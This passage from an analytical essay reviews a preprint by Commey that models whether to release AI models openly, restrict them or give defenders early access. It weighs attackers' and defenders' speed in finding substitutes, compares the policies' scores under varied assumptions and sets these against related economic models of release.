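If the model is equally useful to everyone ($q = 1$), sophisticated attackers gain about 0.39 from release after one year, and defenders gain 0.50. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full 1, because they would have nothing without release.

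These figures are gains in capability, and a unit of capability may not do as much harm in one group's hands as it prevents in another's. Suppose a unit does exactly as much harm in sophisticated attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands. Before counting opportunistic attackers, release then gives a net gain of 0.11 units of protection (0.50 minus 0.39). Opportunistic attackers cancel that gain if a unit in their hands does 11% as much harm, even before counting any irreversible loss. The argument that serious attackers have substitutes anyway is therefore not enough to justify release.

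The ordering can also reverse, with attackers gaining more from release than defenders. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, defenders would gain 0.22 from release and attackers 0.82. If a model were five times as useful for attack as for defence, attackers could gain more even if they found substitutes four times as fast. With rates of 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders, attackers would gain 0.68 and defenders 0.61.

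### When release overtakes control

The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less control achieves against them. Commey works this out for a simpler version in which harm is proportional to capability, with each unit of attackers' capability doing $\alpha$ units of harm a year. Under control, these attackers do discounted harm of

$$\frac{\alpha q_S}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_S+\rho}$$

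That is zero if they never find a substitute, and it approaches $\alpha q_S/\rho$ if they find one almost immediately. Under release the harm is always $\alpha q_S/\rho$. Let $G$ be how far release would trail control if these attackers never found a substitute. Release catches up when the harm they do under control equals $G$, which happens at the rate

$$\lambda_S^* = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\rho G}{\alpha q_S}$$

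An example with $\rho = 0.35$, $\alpha q_S = 1.10$ and invented values of $G$ shows how sensitive the threshold is.

| Release's initial disadvantage $G$ | Threshold rate | Release is better if attackers' average wait is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 6 years |
| 2 | 0.61 | 20 months |
| 3 | 7.35 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | None | Never |

In the last row, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes. Control prevents at most 3.14 ($\alpha q_S/\rho$) of harm from these attackers, so release could make up only that much even if they had substitutes from the start. A disadvantage of 4 must come partly from something else, such as opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses. There is also no threshold if release is already better when these attackers have no substitute, for example because it brings very large benefits.

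Open-weight models have trailed restricted ones by four to seven months. With a lag that long, release is the better policy in the first two rows and restriction is better in the last two. People who agree about the lag can therefore reasonably disagree about release.

### Whether defenders finish first

A defender-first window gives a head start only if the selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The chance that they finish around time $t$, with attackers still searching, is $\mu e^{-\mu t}$ times $e^{-\lambda_S t}$. Adding this up over the window gives

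$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

The baseline $\mu$ of 2.5 means that deployment takes about five months on average.

| Length of the window | Attackers' average wait is 4 months ($\lambda_S = 3$) | Attackers' average wait is 12.6 months ($\lambda_S = 0.95$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 9% |
| 4 months | 38% | 50% |
| 1 year | 45% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 45% | 72% |

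If attackers need four months on average, the probability can't exceed about 45%, however long the developer waits. Extending the window from four months to a year adds only seven percentage points. Deploying repairs twice as fast would raise the limit to about 63%, so funding engineers to test and install them may help more than a longer period of exclusive access.

The formula describes one typical deployment. It leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, faulty repairs and differences between deployments, such as a bank and a water utility.

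### The baseline ranking

For the full comparison, Commey again uses the version of the model in which large gaps do disproportionate harm, and picks the window length with the best score. The last column below gives the scores reported in the preprint. The other columns follow from the preprint's formulas and baseline values.

| Policy | Benefits | Continuing harm | Delay and irreversible losses | Score |
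|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.38 | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

Controlled access and safeguarded open weights lead to almost the same continuing harm. Open weights do worse on irreversible losses and rank higher only because Commey assumes they bring much larger benefits, including privacy, competition and local control. If every policy had the benefits of controlled access, controlled access would rank first and the best window, which would then be the full two years, would rank second at about −1.57. The baseline therefore supports open weights for their wider advantages but does not show that they make people safer.

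The window's narrow lead should also be interpreted cautiously. The window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation. By the end of it, sophisticated attackers would have a substitute about 80% of the time, so part of the window's value comes from postponing opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

Safeguards do well under the baseline assumption that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though users can remove them. Nobody has measured that share, and it may be far too high for a model like GLM-5.3, whose altered versions appeared within days. But with the other baseline values unchanged, safeguards would need to deter only about 14% of this misuse to be worth having.

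### Varying the assumptions

Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights scored best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

A 43.6% share means that safeguarded weights won in 43.6% of the combinations Commey chose to examine. The shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Changing the input ranges, such as the reference range of 0.10 to 1.40 for yearly opportunistic harm, changes the shares without any new evidence. Commey repeated the analysis with narrower and wider ranges for every input.

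| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Safeguarded weights or the window | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

With the wide ranges, safeguarded weights alone came out best 33.4% of the time, only slightly more often than controlled access. Someone could cite the narrow analysis to argue that controlled access is almost never best, or the wide one to argue that it is best about as often as any other option.

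Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of 0.227. Many of these near ties were between safeguarded release today and the same release after a delay.

The best policy in the model depends strongly on the assumed level of opportunistic misuse. Control is best in 2.5% of input combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of release grow. Making sophisticated attackers faster at finding substitutes has a smaller effect, lowering control's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. In this model, the number of attackers without substitutes matters more than whether sophisticated attackers have them, which has been the focus of public debate.

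### Where the assumptions fail

The constant rate of finding substitutes fits the main route badly. With an average wait of four months, it implies a 22% chance that attackers find a substitute in the first month, when a rival laboratory has hardly had time to react. If the substitute always arrived after exactly four months, the selected defenders would finish first about 57% of the time, compared with the 45% limit above. The baseline rate for attackers also looks slow for 2026. It implies a wait of more than a year, whereas anyone able to run a large open-weight model has recently waited four to seven months at most.

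Commey's assumption that each group searches independently is a bigger problem. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders got it on the same day. Opportunistic attackers got it too, although in Commey's model, control protects against them indefinitely.

Suppose the baseline changes slightly, so that a rival publishes an equivalent model after four months on average and nobody finds a substitute before then. From the day of the rival's release, outcomes are the same as if the first developer had published with safeguards, including the irreversible losses. Controlled access then scores −1.116 and immediate safeguarded release −1.112. The original difference of 0.35 nearly disappears, because the developer's choice affects only the months before the rival's release. I think this version is closer to what happened in 2026. It suggests that a single developer's decision matters less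 than both sides claim, unless restriction also slows rivals down.

Access is also all or nothing in Commey's model, so a substitute is either adequate or useless. Kimi K3 could get through a simulated network but never built a complete browser exploit, so it was an adequate substitute for some attackers but not others. A more realistic version would need a separate waiting time for each task.

The model includes catastrophe only as an assumed loss within $I$. At the baseline, raising the irreversible loss by 0.35 would make immediate safeguarded release worse than control. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster about 200 times as bad as all the continuing harm in the model would add that much. If the disaster were about 460 times as bad, the same chance would make even a two-year defender-first window worse than control. Disasters of that size may seem far-fetched for software flaws but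 not for an engineered pandemic, so for biology the answer depends almost entirely on a number the analyst has to assume.

### Other models of release

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a software maker that responds to the deadline for publishing a flaw, whereas Commey's defenders work at the same speed however long the window is. Arora, Telang and Xu also show that giving the maker more time does not always produce a better patch.

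Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled the race over each flaw in more detail. In their game, a laboratory first announces how long it will keep a new model from attackers. Attackers and defenders then take one step a week. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch. Attackers have to either find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from the released patch.

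Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model used. If both sides have Mythos Preview, attackers need about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders need about ten to release a patch. If only defenders have it and attackers still use the older Claude Opus 4.6, attackers need nearly 12 weeks, so defenders tend to finish first. Upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but hardly changes defenders' losses.

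For the release of Mythos Preview, the best early-access period for defenders was 24 weeks when the game included two flaws and 12 weeks when it included one. Some early-access period was best in 80% to 95% of the researchers' trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. These results appear to support early access more strongly than Commey's does, but they assume that attackers cannot find a substitute for the restricted model. If attackers could find one after an average wait of four months, they would have it before the 24 weeks ended about three-quarters of the time.

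The inputs are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the weekly chances from benchmark results. They varied only those estimates across trials, and fixed the laboratory's cost of delay at a level where a window of intermediate length was best in their test case.

Neither model explains where substitutes come from. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, partly explain this by treating publication as a move in a race. A company that publishes gets help from outsiders but also helps its competitors, and it cares about its position relative to the best of them. If publishing would advance a trailing company by three points and the leader by one, the trailing company publishes because doing so narrows the gap by two. A leader keeps its model closed if publishing would advance it by three points but its closest rival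 by five.

Mladenovic and colleagues reach a similar result in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), finding that a larger quality lead over open alternatives favours staying closed. If this is right, companies behind the frontier will keep releasing open substitutes even if one leader keeps its model closed. But the paper measures social welfare by total scientific progress and leaves out misuse, so it helps predict when companies will release models but not whether they should.

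*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) instead represents openness as a number between 0 and 1 and studies how scoring it affects developers' incentives. This suits a regulator who wants to reward openness, but a single number does not distinguish vetting users from adding safeguards, and that difference matters a great deal for security.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an effect that Commey's calculation omits. Restriction without a supervised alternative may reduce the visibility of misuse more than it reduces the risk. An attacker who would have used a monitored service might download a foreign model instead, and investigators would lose the service's records.

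### What could be measured

Commey lists six kinds of missing evidence. Most of them could be collected, at least roughly.

| Missing evidence | A possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' wait for a substitute | Date of the first comparable open-weight model, as an upper limit | Theft and resold access go unreported |
| Defenders' wait and costs | Time from applying for a model to using it legally | Many defenders never apply |
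| Speed of deployment | Time from access to an installed repair | Averages mislead if they omit unfinished repairs |
| Harm from newly enabled attackers | Trials of what unskilled people can do with and without the model | A laboratory task is not a crime |
| Extra protection from wider participation | Repairs in similar projects with and without access | Projects differ in staff and code |
| Blocked defensive work | Refusal rates and time to get an exception | Developers hold the records |

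Developers could start by recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published and when each kind of user could run it. The gaps between the first three vary widely. The full GPT-2 weights came out about nine months after the model was announced, while Meta published the Llama 3.1 weights on the day of the announcement. The fourth date is usually not recorded, and a small hospital may never be able to run a very large model.

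Commey would also tie defender-first windows to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, and would review a decision when a rival publishes weights, running costs fall sharply or promised repairs don't appear. These rules make sense even if one rejects the rest of the calculation. I would put trials with unskilled people first among the missing measurements. In Commey's analysis, whether control was best depended more on opportunistic misuse than on faster substitution, and researchers have measured the lag of open-weight models several times but not how many attackers a release adds.
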